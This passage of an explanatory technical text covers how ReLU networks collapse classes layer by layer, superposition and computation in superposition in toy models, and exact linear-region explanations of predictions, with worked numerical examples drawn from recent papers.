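| B | (2.5, 2), (3.5, 2) | unchanged | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| C | (−1, 4), (1, 4) | unchanged | unchanged | (0.5, 3) |

The order in which the layers collapse the classes matters. Class B initially lies inside the area spanned by A and C, so no line separates it from both, and the first layer could not have collapsed it. Once A has shrunk to (0.5, 1), the line x1 = 2 separates B from everything else.

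Two neurons are enough for the first layer:

ReLU(x1 + 10x2 − 10.5) and ReLU(−x1 + 10x2 − 9.5)

Both first-layer pre-activations are zero at (0.5, 1), negative for all three inputs in class A and positive for all the others. One second-layer neuron has weights of −1.95 and 2.05 and a bias of 5, and the other has weights of −2.05 and 1.95 and a bias of 7. The input (2.5, 2) from class B gives first-layer outputs of 12 and 8, which nearly cancel when weighted in the second layer and leave both pre-activations at −2. Class A gives first-layer outputs of zero, but the biases turn both second-layer neurons on, so a class that activates no neurons in one layer can still activate neurons in the next.

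The theorem covers Q classes of inputs with M coordinates each, provided the class means are linearly independent, which requires Q to be at most M. The network has Q hidden layers of M neurons and an affine output layer. The means of three classes in a plane cannot be linearly independent, but in the example they become so when each input is given a third coordinate that is always 1.

The proof goes through the classes in order:

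1. A finite set of training points leaves some room around the hyperplane, so a pair of very wide cones with a common tip at p can replace it. The backward cone contains the class to be collapsed, and the forward cone contains everything else.
2. The weights rotate the forward cone and squeeze it sideways until it fits where all pre-activations are positive. The backward cone then fits where they are all negative. The squeeze in the example is by a factor of 10.
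3. The ReLU leaves the forward cone unchanged and sends the whole backward cone to p. Earlier classes stay collapsed, because their points lie in the forward cone.
4. After Q layers, only Q distinct points remain. They are linearly independent, so the output layer can map each one exactly to the label of its class.

The squared-error training loss is then zero. Chen and Muñoz Ewald split a version of this loss into the spread of outputs within each class and the distance between each class's average output and its label. In their networks, the hidden layers remove the spread and the output layer removes the distance.

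Layers can keep classes separate while moving them closer together. In the example, every class moves halfway towards the common centre, so the collapsed points are half as far apart as the original means. The output layer can easily correct for this shrinkage, but it could not separate classes that overlapped.

In the best case, an angle, a direction and a position along a line segment describe each layer, for a total of Q(M + 2) numbers. For ten classes of 784-pixel images, that would be 7,860 numbers, compared with over six million entries in the ten weight matrices. The total does not depend on the number of training examples, but it relies on the assumption that the data are sequentially separable, and the paper does not test whether any real dataset is.

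For data in small, well-separated balls, the hidden layers can be narrower, with any widths that never increase and never fall below Q.

### When a layer leaves its class alone

The same construction also produces networks that are stuck. If the example's two first-layer biases rise by 19, to 8.5 and 9.5, all pre-activations for A, B and C become positive. The ReLU then clips nothing, and the layer leaves A as spread out as before. A small change to the weights or biases does not help, because the pre-activations stay positive and the layer remains affine on the training data.

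In 2023, Chen and Muñoz Ewald proved that such failures can be local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. They assumed tightly clustered classes and gave the input and every layer exactly Q dimensions, where Q is the number of classes. Each of the Q hidden layers either collapses its class or leaves it alone, which gives 2^Q combinations. One reaches zero loss, and the other 2^Q − 1 are poor local minima (7 for three classes and 1,023 for ten). The minima are flat in some directions, since the biases can vary over a range without changing the best loss that the output layer can reach. The proof leaves open whether there are other local minima.

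If no layer collapses its class, the whole network is affine on the training data and fits them no better than linear regression. This can still be good enough for classification. Suppose two classes lie within 0.1 of (10, 0) and (0, 10), and their labels are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dividing the inputs by 10 gives outputs within 0.01 of the labels, so every point is classified correctly even though the loss is not zero.

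Chen and Muñoz Ewald could not extend the count of 2^Q − 1 to sequentially separable data. Their earlier proof relied on a formula for equal dimensions. The choices are also no longer independent. In the example, if the first layer does not collapse A, the second layer has no line it can use to collapse B.

### Classes that no hyperplane separates

Sequential separability still requires a hyperplane for every class, so it excludes XOR. *Explicit neural network classifiers for non-separable data* (Muñoz Ewald, 2025) replaces the hyperplane with a cone. If one class lies inside the backward cone and the other lies outside it, a single truncation map makes the two classes linearly separable. The map sends every point of the inside class to the tip. Each point of the other class has at least one positive pre-activation, so it lands elsewhere on the forward cone, and a hyperplane close to the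 tip separates the two classes. A second hidden layer and an affine output layer then bring the loss to zero.

XOR meets this condition with the neurons ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1) and ReLU(2x2 − x1 − 1), whose cone has its tip at (1, 1):

| Input | Pre-activations | Truncated position | Sum of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1, −1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, −2 | (5/3, 4/3) | 1 |
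| (0, 1) | −2, 1 | (4/3, 5/3) | 1 |

The line x1 + x2 = 2.5 separates the truncated classes. Unlike the difference and stripe networks, this XOR network has a full-rank weight matrix, so the truncation map describes it exactly.

Concentric classes are harder to separate. If one class surrounds the other in a plane, any cone in that plane that contains the inner class also contains part of the outer class, because a cone extends to infinity. Muñoz Ewald solves this by making the first hidden layer one neuron wider than the input. The construction requires a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) that contains all of the inner class and none of the outer class.

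Take the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Three neurons, one for each side, are all silent inside it:

ReLU(−x1 − 1), ReLU(−x2 − 1) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Outside the triangle, at least one of the three outputs is positive. We can turn this into a truncation map by placing the plane at height 0 in three-dimensional space. With suitable weights for the third dimension, the backward cone has its tip at height 1 above (0, 0) and meets the plane exactly in the triangle. The map sends the inner class to the tip and lifts every outer point higher, to a height of 1 plus a third of the sum of the three outputs.

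| Input | Class | Neuron outputs | Height after truncation | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | inner | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 1) | inner | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| (3, 0) | outer | 0, 0, 2 | 1.67 | 9 |
| (−2, −2) | outer | 1, 1, 0 | 1.67 | 8 |
| (0, −4) | outer | 0, 3, 0 | 2 | 16 |

A horizontal plane at height 1.5 separates these points. Muñoz Ewald compares the first layer to a standard technique for support vector machines, which are classifiers that look for the separating hyperplane with the widest margin. The technique adds the squared norm x1² + x2² as an extra coordinate, which bends the input plane into a smooth bowl with the inner class at the bottom. The ReLU layer produces a similar bowl with a single point at the bottom and flat sides.

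The extra neuron is necessary for a boundary that closes around the inner class. Muñoz Ewald cites a 2019 proof by Jesse Johnson that ReLU networks of any depth cannot approximate functions with such boundaries if they are no wider than their input. Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, still separate a class from one that surrounds it using seven layers of only two neurons. Each layer squashes many of the points together and the next carries them to one side, a method they call shear. By Johnson's result, that network's boundary must have a gap somewhere, even if few data points lie near it.

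The title of their paper refers to folding, which differs from truncation. Folding a line at zero with an absolute value sends 3 and −3 to the same point but keeps −3 and −5 apart. Truncating it with a ReLU sends both −3 and −5 to 0 but keeps 3 separate from them. Folding therefore suits classes that occur in several matching places, while truncation suits a class that can be cut off from the rest.

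### Do trained networks collapse their classes?

Chen and Muñoz Ewald construct all their classifiers explicitly, which proves that weights with these properties exist but not that training finds them. The closest evidence from trained networks is neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported in 2020. They kept training image classifiers that already classified practically every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for each class converged on their class mean. The class means moved towards equal distances and angles from one another, and the networks increasingly chose the class with the nearest mean.

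Chen and Muñoz Ewald present their construction as one way a trained network could remove the variation within classes. Their networks also resemble the trained ones in how they treat new inputs. Chen and Muñoz Ewald show that their 2023 network truncates a new input and assigns it to the nearest collapsed point, using a distance that depends on the output layer. But the collapsed points stay close to the class means of the original data, and nothing in the construction makes them equally spaced.

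Neural collapse in the last layer does not show how the earlier layers produced it. In 2023 Hangfeng He and Weijie Su measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them at each layer of trained networks. They found that each layer reduced this ratio by roughly the same factor, which suggests that trained networks tighten many classes a little at every layer. If a network instead collapsed ten equally spread classes one per layer, the total spread within classes would fall by 10% at the first layer, by 50% at the ninth and by 100% at the tenth.

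A network built by this method for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would have 1,000 hidden layers, far more than ordinary image classifiers use. If those classifiers collapse classes at all, they must therefore collapse many in each layer.

It is also unclear whether the symmetric arrangement that Papyan and colleagues found is the best one for several layers at once. In 2024 Peter Súkeník, Christoph Lampert and Marco Mondelli analysed a simplified model in which the inputs to the final layers can take any values. They found that when training penalises large weights and there are many layers and classes, some solutions have a lower total loss than the symmetric arrangement, with class means that occupy fewer dimensions.

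A more direct test would apply a trained network's truncation maps to its training examples and record the spread of each class after every layer. If the network worked like the construction in the proof, one class at a time would shrink to a point while the others kept their shape. If all classes shrank together, the truncation maps would still describe each layer correctly, but the network would not be collapsing the classes one by one as the construction does.

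## How can a layer handle more features than it has neurons?

In the previous section's networks that collapse one class per layer, every hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes. A layer can handle more features than it has neurons if only a few features are present in any one input. In the simplest case, the layer stores two features in a single number.

### Two features in one number

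Let the features f1 and f2 be zero or positive, and store them with weights 1 and −1 as h = f1 − f2. The next layer recovers f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h):

| Input (f1, f2) | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When (f1, f2) = (1, 0), the readout of f2 has a pre-activation of −1. This unwanted response to f1 is called interference. Because it is negative, the ReLU sets it to 0, and both readouts are correct. At (1, 1), the features cancel before the ReLU, so both readouts are 0. At (1, 0.4), the readout of f2 is 0 and the readout of f1 is 0.6, which is 0.4 too low.

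These readouts are the two hidden neurons of the difference network, which also merges (1, 1) with (0, 0). Merging them was correct for XOR but is an error here, and the error matters little only if the two features are rarely active together.

Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the shared number with one that stores f1 perfectly and ignores f2. Sharing gets both features wrong when both are active, so its expected squared error is 2p². Ignoring f2 gives an expected squared error of p.

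| p | Chance that both are active | Error when sharing | Error when ignoring f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. If the second method guesses the average value p for f2 instead of zero, its error falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below 1/3. In both cases, the advantage of sharing grows as the features become sparse, meaning that each is zero for most inputs.

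The advantage also depends on clipping. Half of the variation in h comes from f2, so the best linear readout of f1, which doesn't clip, explains only half of f1's variance, no matter how small p is. A researcher who tested h with a linear readout might wrongly conclude that h barely represents either feature.

### The arrangements that training finds

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to do this with many features. Their model squeezes a list of features x into a smaller vector h = Wx and reads it back with the same weights:

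x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wi of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in the smaller space. The readout of feature i is ReLU(Σj (Wi·Wj)xj + bi), so the interference from another feature j is the overlap Wi·Wj times xj. In the two-feature example, W = [1, −1] and b = 0.

In the training data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With 20 features, five dimensions and dense data, the network stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As the data became sparser, it stored more features by letting them overlap, starting with the less important ones. The same model without the output ReLU never stored more than five.

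When features are sparse enough, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one, and for those inputs the ReLU sets negative interference to zero. Positive interference passes through the ReLU, but a negative bias can remove it. For example, five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon, with directions of length 1. Each feature then has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Without a bias, if one feature has the value 1, its neighbours' readouts are 0.31 instead of zero.

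If we lengthen the directions until their squared length is 1.45 and set every bias to −0.45, the active feature's readout is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours get 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0. But weaker inputs are then read too low, so a feature with the value 0.5 gives only 0.28. Elhage and colleagues' trained pentagons had only a slight negative bias, which left some of the positive interference in place.

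No arrangement avoids all overlap. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m. The pentagon's total is 7.5, exactly this minimum, but 87% of it comes from negative overlaps, which the ReLU sets to zero when only one feature is active.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the features formed small groups with regular shapes:

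| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The groups lie at right angles to one another, so features interfere only with others in their own group. Features tended to form opposite pairs, as in the two-feature example, over a wide range of sparsity levels.

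When three feature directions form a triangle, each pair has an overlap of −1/2, and the readout quickly fails as more features become active. The input (1, 0, 0) gives pre-activations of 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the readout is exact. The input (1, 1, 0) gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both active features are read out at half their value. For (1, 1, 1), the contributions cancel and every output is zero.

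Elhage and colleagues suspect that the regular shapes are partly specific to their model, in which all the features are alike. When they made one feature of a pentagon much sparser than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite features, and the network stopped representing the fifth feature.

### From storing features to computing with them

A classifier also has to combine features, and each new combination seems to need its own neuron. Computation in superposition means that a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

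In an early example, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of many sparse inputs. The network shared its neurons among the inputs instead of giving each input its own pair of ReLUs. One neuron could then excite the output of an unrelated feature, and the network compensated for this harmful interference with a second neuron that inhibited the same output more strongly. The two effects were added after the hidden ReLU, leaving negative interference, which was harmless because the output's ReLU clipped it to zero.

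In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a harder task they call universal AND. The inputs are m features, each 0 or 1, with at most s active at once. The hidden layer must let a linear readout recover the AND of every pair of features. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), but this takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

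Their construction shares neurons among the pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. Every connection has weight 1 and exists with a small probability q.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it turns on when at least two of its inputs are active.
3. To read out the AND of a and b, find all the neurons connected to both and average their outputs.

With 40,000 neurons and q = 0.05, for example, a pair of inputs shares about 40,000 × 0.05² = 100 neurons. For the pair a and b, those 100 neurons respond on average as follows:

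| Active inputs | Outputs of the 100 neurons | Readout | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | all give 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 95 give 1, and the 5 that also read c give 2 | 1.05 | 1 |
| a, c | the 5 that also read c give 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| c, d | almost none read both c and d | 0.0025 | 0 |

Each neuron alone is a poor AND gate because it also turns on for many other pairs. Those other pairs differ from neuron to neuron, so the average across neurons is accurate, and thresholding it at 1/2 gives the exact answer.

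The proof sets q to log²m/√d, where d is the number of neurons. If one member of the pair is active, the error is of order s² log²m/√d, and if neither is active, it is of order s³ log⁴m/d. For a fixed s, a number of neurons proportional to log⁸m/ε² keeps the error below ε for every allowed input. For large m, this number grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but m must be very large before it is the smaller of the two. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ with logarithms to base 2. If the constant of proportionality were 1, keeping the error below 0.1 would take 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times the number of pairs.

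The layer's inputs can also be in superposition. The layer then first recovers each input approximately from its direction, and the errors in this recovery increase the width it needs. In Hänni and colleagues' theorem, the required width is about √m/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, though their abstract gives the larger figure m^(2/3).

Errors would build up if such layers followed one another directly. The construction for deep networks therefore alternates computing layers with layers that push the values back towards 0 and 1. This allows a network of width d to simulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5 on almost all sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that this result has only a proof sketch.

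Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. This weakens a common kind of evidence that a network has learned to compute the AND of two features, which is that a researcher can read it from a hidden layer. The AND may be readable just because the layer is wide, whether or not later layers use it.

### The circuit that training found

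Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal AND to see whether they would learn this construction. His standard network had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs. Each input and each output had its own coordinate, so the only shortage was of hidden neurons.

The networks learned a different circuit. Each neuron's weights were all roughly either 0.1 or −0.25. About three quarters were positive, with no visible pattern in which inputs had positive weights. No weight was near zero, so every neuron depended on every input and contributed to every output.

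To see how this produces an AND, pick two inputs and sort the neurons by their weights for those two. Type A has two positive weights, type C has two negative ones, and types B1 and B2 have one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and all the other inputs at zero, the outputs are:

| Neuron type | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
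| B1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4 × (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the ReLU, the readout would be zero for all four inputs, because A and C together contain the same weights as B1 and B2 together. At (1, 1), for example, the pre-activations are 0.25, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.45, and 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0. The ReLU clips the three negative values to zero, so they no longer cancel the 0.25, which is the signal for AND.

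The other active inputs add noise to each neuron, and the readout averages this noise over all the neurons of each type. Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout is of order s²/d, compared with s/(√d log²m) for the sparse construction, so the dense circuit should be more accurate as long as s is well below √d/log²m. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also favours the dense circuit because it spreads the computation over many small weights.

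The estimate applies to very large networks and does not explain his result for the size of network he trained. With m = 100 and d = 1,000, the sparse construction's connection probability log²m/√d would be 0.67 with natural logarithms and above 1 with base 2, so the construction would not be sparse.

Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, the networks kept the dense circuit. The circuit broke down when the inputs were less sparse. With about ten or more inputs active, some networks learned only roughly 0.4 times the sum of a pair's two inputs, which gives 0.4 when one is active and 0.8 when both are.

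### Codes in the signs of the weights

Most tasks need only some combinations of features, which changes how many neurons are necessary. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers networks that must be able to compute any list of k pairwise ANDs, in any order. There are k! orders, so the weights must hold about k log k bits to specify one. A network with n neurons in each of a fixed number of layers has on the order of n² weights, each with a fixed number of bits, so n must be at least of order √(k log k).

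Storing k sparse features takes only about log k dimensions. Ignoring constants and using base 2, a million features would need 20 dimensions to store but almost 4,500 neurons to compute. Hänni and colleagues' theorem gives a smaller number of neurons, but it does not contradict this, because universal AND is one fixed task and the outputs are selected in the readout, whose weights they do not count.

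Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their lower bound and makes no errors when at most two inputs are active. It routes the inputs of each AND to a set of neurons assigned to that AND, and these sets can overlap. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) call this feature channel coding and look for it in trained networks.

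In their example, a layer computes x3 AND x6 on neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs have weight 1 on these two neurons and 0 on all others, so each of the two computes ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1). The set {4, 10} is the code of this AND. Suppose the layer also computes x2 AND x4 with the code {4, 7}. The signs of the weights are then:

| | x2 | x3 | x4 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 4 | + | + | + | + |
| Neuron 7 | + | 0 | + | 0 |
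| Neuron 10 | 0 | + | 0 | + |

Neuron 4 is hard to interpret on its own because it turns on for any two of the four inputs. The columns are easier to read. x3 and x6 have matching columns, and so do x2 and x4, so we can see what the layer combines without running it on any data.

The table also shows why the codes should overlap as little as possible. If x2 and x3 are active, neuron 4 outputs 1 and the other two output 0. Averaging over the code {4, 10} then gives 0.5 for x3 AND x6, halfway between "no" (0) and "yes" (1). If the codes had ten neurons each and shared only one, the error would be 0.1.

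Adler and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on logical formulas, mainly ORs of many ANDs. Matching sign patterns emerged gradually during training and appeared much more often than they would by chance. For ORs of ANDs without negations, and for a simple one-dimensional vision task, the researchers recovered the codes and the computation from the weights alone. The patterns also appeared in networks trained on formulas with negated variables. Networks trained on ANDs of ORs learned a similar code by rewriting the formula with negations.

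As the formulas grew, the networks could no longer fit enough codes with little overlap, and accuracy fell. The networks didn't seem to have another method. The evidence comes almost entirely from Boolean formulas and single hidden layers, and the paper's work on deeper networks is preliminary.

Newgas's dense circuit has no such codes, possibly because its task is different. Universal AND pairs every input with every other, so no input has particular partners to share a code with, whereas each variable in a formula has only a few partners.

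### The dispute over compressed computation

Neither study shows whether training produces computation in superposition when a network must give many separate outputs from too few neurons. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues proposed a test case called compressed computation. A network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons receives 100 sparse features between −1 and 1 and must compute the ReLU of each. A naive solution computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. Each ignored feature adds an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average loss per active feature is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss and treated all 100 features alike, which suggested that it was computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

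Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a study first presented at a 2025 workshop, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. Braun's network first embeds the 100 features in 1,000 dimensions along fixed random directions. A residual connection carries them to the output, and the target is x + ReLU(x). The random directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection delivers (I − M)x instead of x, where M is a matrix of small overlaps. The neurons therefore have to supply

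ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term mixes the features, which makes a low loss easier to reach. With M set to zero, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term went straight back to the naive loss when training continued without that term. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. The weights of the 50 neurons lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of M.

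This is good evidence that the network was using the mixing term, although the term does not fully explain the learned weights. Weights built by hand from M alone also beat the naive solution, but by less than the trained ones did. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single runs and have no error bars.

A commenter on the online version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* suggested that a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily might produce actual computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (who also supervised the earlier study) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing term, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square.

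A simplified calculation shows why the exponent matters. Leave out the hidden ReLUs and store 100 features in 50 dimensions with a linear readout. Assume that one feature is active with the value 1, that its interference is spread evenly over the other 99, and that the readout multiplies everything by a constant c. The total errors, averaged over the choice of active feature, are:

| Solution | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
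|---|---|---|
| Store 50 features, drop 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share, with c = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Share, with c = 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.0056 |

Squared error gives sharing no advantage even at its best setting, c = 0.5. The fourth power strongly favours sharing, because many small errors count for much less than one large one. Linda argues in a July 2026 forum post that squared error is unusually bad at producing superposition in toy models. Elhage and colleagues did obtain superposition with squared error, but their model has a ReLU after the readout that clips negative interference, whereas nothing clips the outputs of the compressed-computation network.

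The experiments match the calculation. With squared error, the network learned half of the features and ignored the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried larger exponents, from 2.5 to 8, and with every one the network learned all 100 features about equally well in each of ten runs.

They then worked out how the fourth-power network does this. Each feature has weights of about 0.34 on five to seven neurons, which form its code, and about −0.02 on the rest. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. A positive feature turns on the neurons in its code, and the ReLU sets the small negative sums in the others to zero. A negative feature turns off the neurons in its code and only faintly activates others. The output weights roughly invert the input weights. The outputs are scaled down, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1, because this also reduces the interference.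 The slope is close to the best c in the simplified calculation, though the agreement may be partly luck.

To test the codes, the researchers placed the hidden values produced by one feature on the neurons of another feature's code. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, the second feature's output was then the highest. They also rebuilt the network from its list of codes and three numbers: a weight for neurons inside a code, a weight for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the naive solution. Codes designed by hand to overlap as little as possible did about as well, at 1.12 times, so which neurons a feature gets hardly matters.

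The factor of 28 overstates the benefit in squared error because it compares fourth powers, which penalise the naive solution's large errors most. Stronger evidence for computation in superposition comes from the even errors and the swapped codes, which are hard to explain unless the features share neurons. Shi and colleagues accept the code as this network's mechanism. They also point out that it resembles Hänni and colleagues' construction but doesn't meet the conditions of their theorem, which concerns Boolean inputs.

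In the learned solution, neurons that serve more features have smaller weights, but this explains only about two thirds of the variation in weights within a code. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also don't know whether deeper networks would learn similar codes, or whether they would develop correction layers to keep the interference from building up.

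## What can be read exactly from a network's linear regions?

The affine map of an input's region reproduces every logit exactly, even when superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret because many features share them. Researchers have used such maps to explain individual predictions since at least 2018, when *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* presented the OpenBox method.

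### Splitting a logit into contributions

If a logit equals w1x1 + w2x2 + … + c throughout a region, input i contributes wixi, and the contributions and the constant c add up to the logit. This is the split for the logit of A in the two-neuron classifier from the first section:

| Input | Neurons on | From x1 | From x2 | Constant | Logit of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | both | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
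| (1, 3) | h2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| (1.5, −1) | h1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing x1 raises the logit in the first row's region, where its coefficient is 1, and lowers it in the second row's region, where its coefficient is −1.

To explain why a network scores one class above another, we can subtract one logit's formula from the other's. The logit of B is always 1, so subtracting it changes only the constant. Softmax probabilities are not affine functions of the inputs, so dividing a probability among the inputs takes a further rule.

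### One linear model per region

In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues used this formula to build tools for inspecting trained networks. A network has too many regions to list, so they ran the training data through it and kept only the regions that contained at least one example. Each of these regions has its own linear model.

The experiments used four datasets. ChirpWave is an artificial wave, and CoCircles is two noisy concentric circles, one for each class. BostonHouse contains house prices, and FicoHeloc contains credit-risk data. The networks had four hidden layers of 40 neurons, except for BostonHouse, where two layers of 20 were enough.

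| Dataset | Examples | Inputs | Linear models | Regions with a single example or class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChirpWave | 2,000 | 1 | 64 | not given |
| CoCircles | 2,000 | 2 | 530 | 84.9% |
| BostonHouse | 506 | 13 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FicoHeloc | 9,871 | 35 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

Training used 80% of the examples. For FicoHeloc, that is about 7,900 examples in 7,423 regions, so most regions contained only one. A list of 7,423 linear models exactly describes the network on its training data, but the list is almost as long as the data.

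Sudjianto and colleagues therefore summarise the models by comparing each input's coefficient across regions. If the coefficient is large and always positive, the input consistently raises the output. If it is large but changes sign, the input either has a nonlinear effect or interacts with other inputs. They also merge neighbouring regions with similar coefficients and absorb the tiny regions into larger neighbours. The merged model is simpler and sometimes predicts better, but it is no longer the original network.

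They also tested how well each linear model works outside its own region. They used the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the CoCircles network, the model for the second-largest region had an AUC of 0.92 on the 60 training examples in that region and 0.50 on the whole training set, as expected, since no straight line separates concentric circles. On FicoHeloc, some of the models for the largest regions worked well both inside and outside their regions.

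*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) starts from single predictions instead. Its method, ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), runs one input through the network, records which neurons are on, and multiplies the masked weight matrices to get the affine map for that input's region. This takes one matrix multiplication per layer, without enumerating regions. Averaging each feature's contribution over many inputs then ranks the features.

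They applied Re3 to five tables of data and to two sets of small images. For the tables, they used networks with one, two or three hidden layers, the largest with 16, 8 and 4 neurons. Here are the regions that the data reached in the three-layer networks:

| Dataset | Regions reached in training | Regions reached in testing | Test regions not reached in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 35 | 11 | 2 |
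| Wheat seeds | 52 | 25 | 8 |
| Phone motion sensors | 1,226 | 722 | 86 |
| Diabetes survey | 1,456 | 1,035 | 77 |
| Spam emails | 1,981 | 507 | 235 |

Almost half of the regions that the test emails fell in contained no training emails. A catalogue of regions built from training data would have no entry for those test emails, but Re3 can still compute the formulas that apply to them. In a network with a single hidden layer of eight neurons, the test emails fell in only six regions without training emails.

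The regions were easiest to interpret for the iris data, which describe three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. In the two-layer network, nine of the ten test flowers in the largest region were of the species virginica, and petal length and width contributed most to their classification. Barua and colleagues attribute the one error there to sepal measurements taking the place of petal measurements. The network applied the same coefficients to all ten flowers, however, so the misclassified one differed only in its measurements.

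### What the exact sum leaves out

Barua and colleagues report that Re3 reproduces individual predictions without error. The algebra guarantees this for any ReLU network, even one with random weights, so the result confirms that the software works but doesn't show that the contributions are a good explanation.

One reason for doubt is that an input's contribution can differ from the effect of removing that input. At (4, 1) in the two-neuron classifier, x1 has a coefficient of 1, so it contributes 4 to a logit of 2. Subtracting that contribution would leave −2. But the coefficient applies only while both neurons are on, and changing x1 to 0 turns both off. The logit then becomes 0, so removing x1 lowers it by 2 rather than 4.

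Contributions also depend on where zero falls on each input's scale. A temperature of 0 °C contributes nothing, but the same temperature entered as 32 °F can contribute a lot, even if the network's weights are adjusted to give the same output. A black pixel with the value 0 also contributes nothing, although its blackness may be what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Barua and colleagues standardise their inputs, so an average measurement contributes nothing.

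The formula also doesn't explain why the input is in its region. An exact answer would list the linear inequality that each hidden neuron imposes. But one of Sudjianto and colleagues' larger networks has 160 hidden neurons, so the list would have 160 inequalities. Most of them involve every input variable, and it is difficult to find the few that matter.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds a linear model from a chosen subset of the hidden units instead of all of them. Different subsets give different explanations of the same input, so someone has to choose the one that answers their question. The paper proposes an algorithm for choosing subsets whose explanations are consistent with the output.

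To estimate how far an input can move before the formula changes, Re3 divides each neuron's pre-activation by the length of its weight vector and takes the smallest result. For the three-layer iris network, the median over the test flowers was 0.109, or about a tenth of a standard deviation of a measurement. Barua and colleagues treat this distance as a safe range for what-if questions, but the calculation is correct only for the first layer. In later layers, it measures how far the previous layer's outputs can move, not how far the input can.

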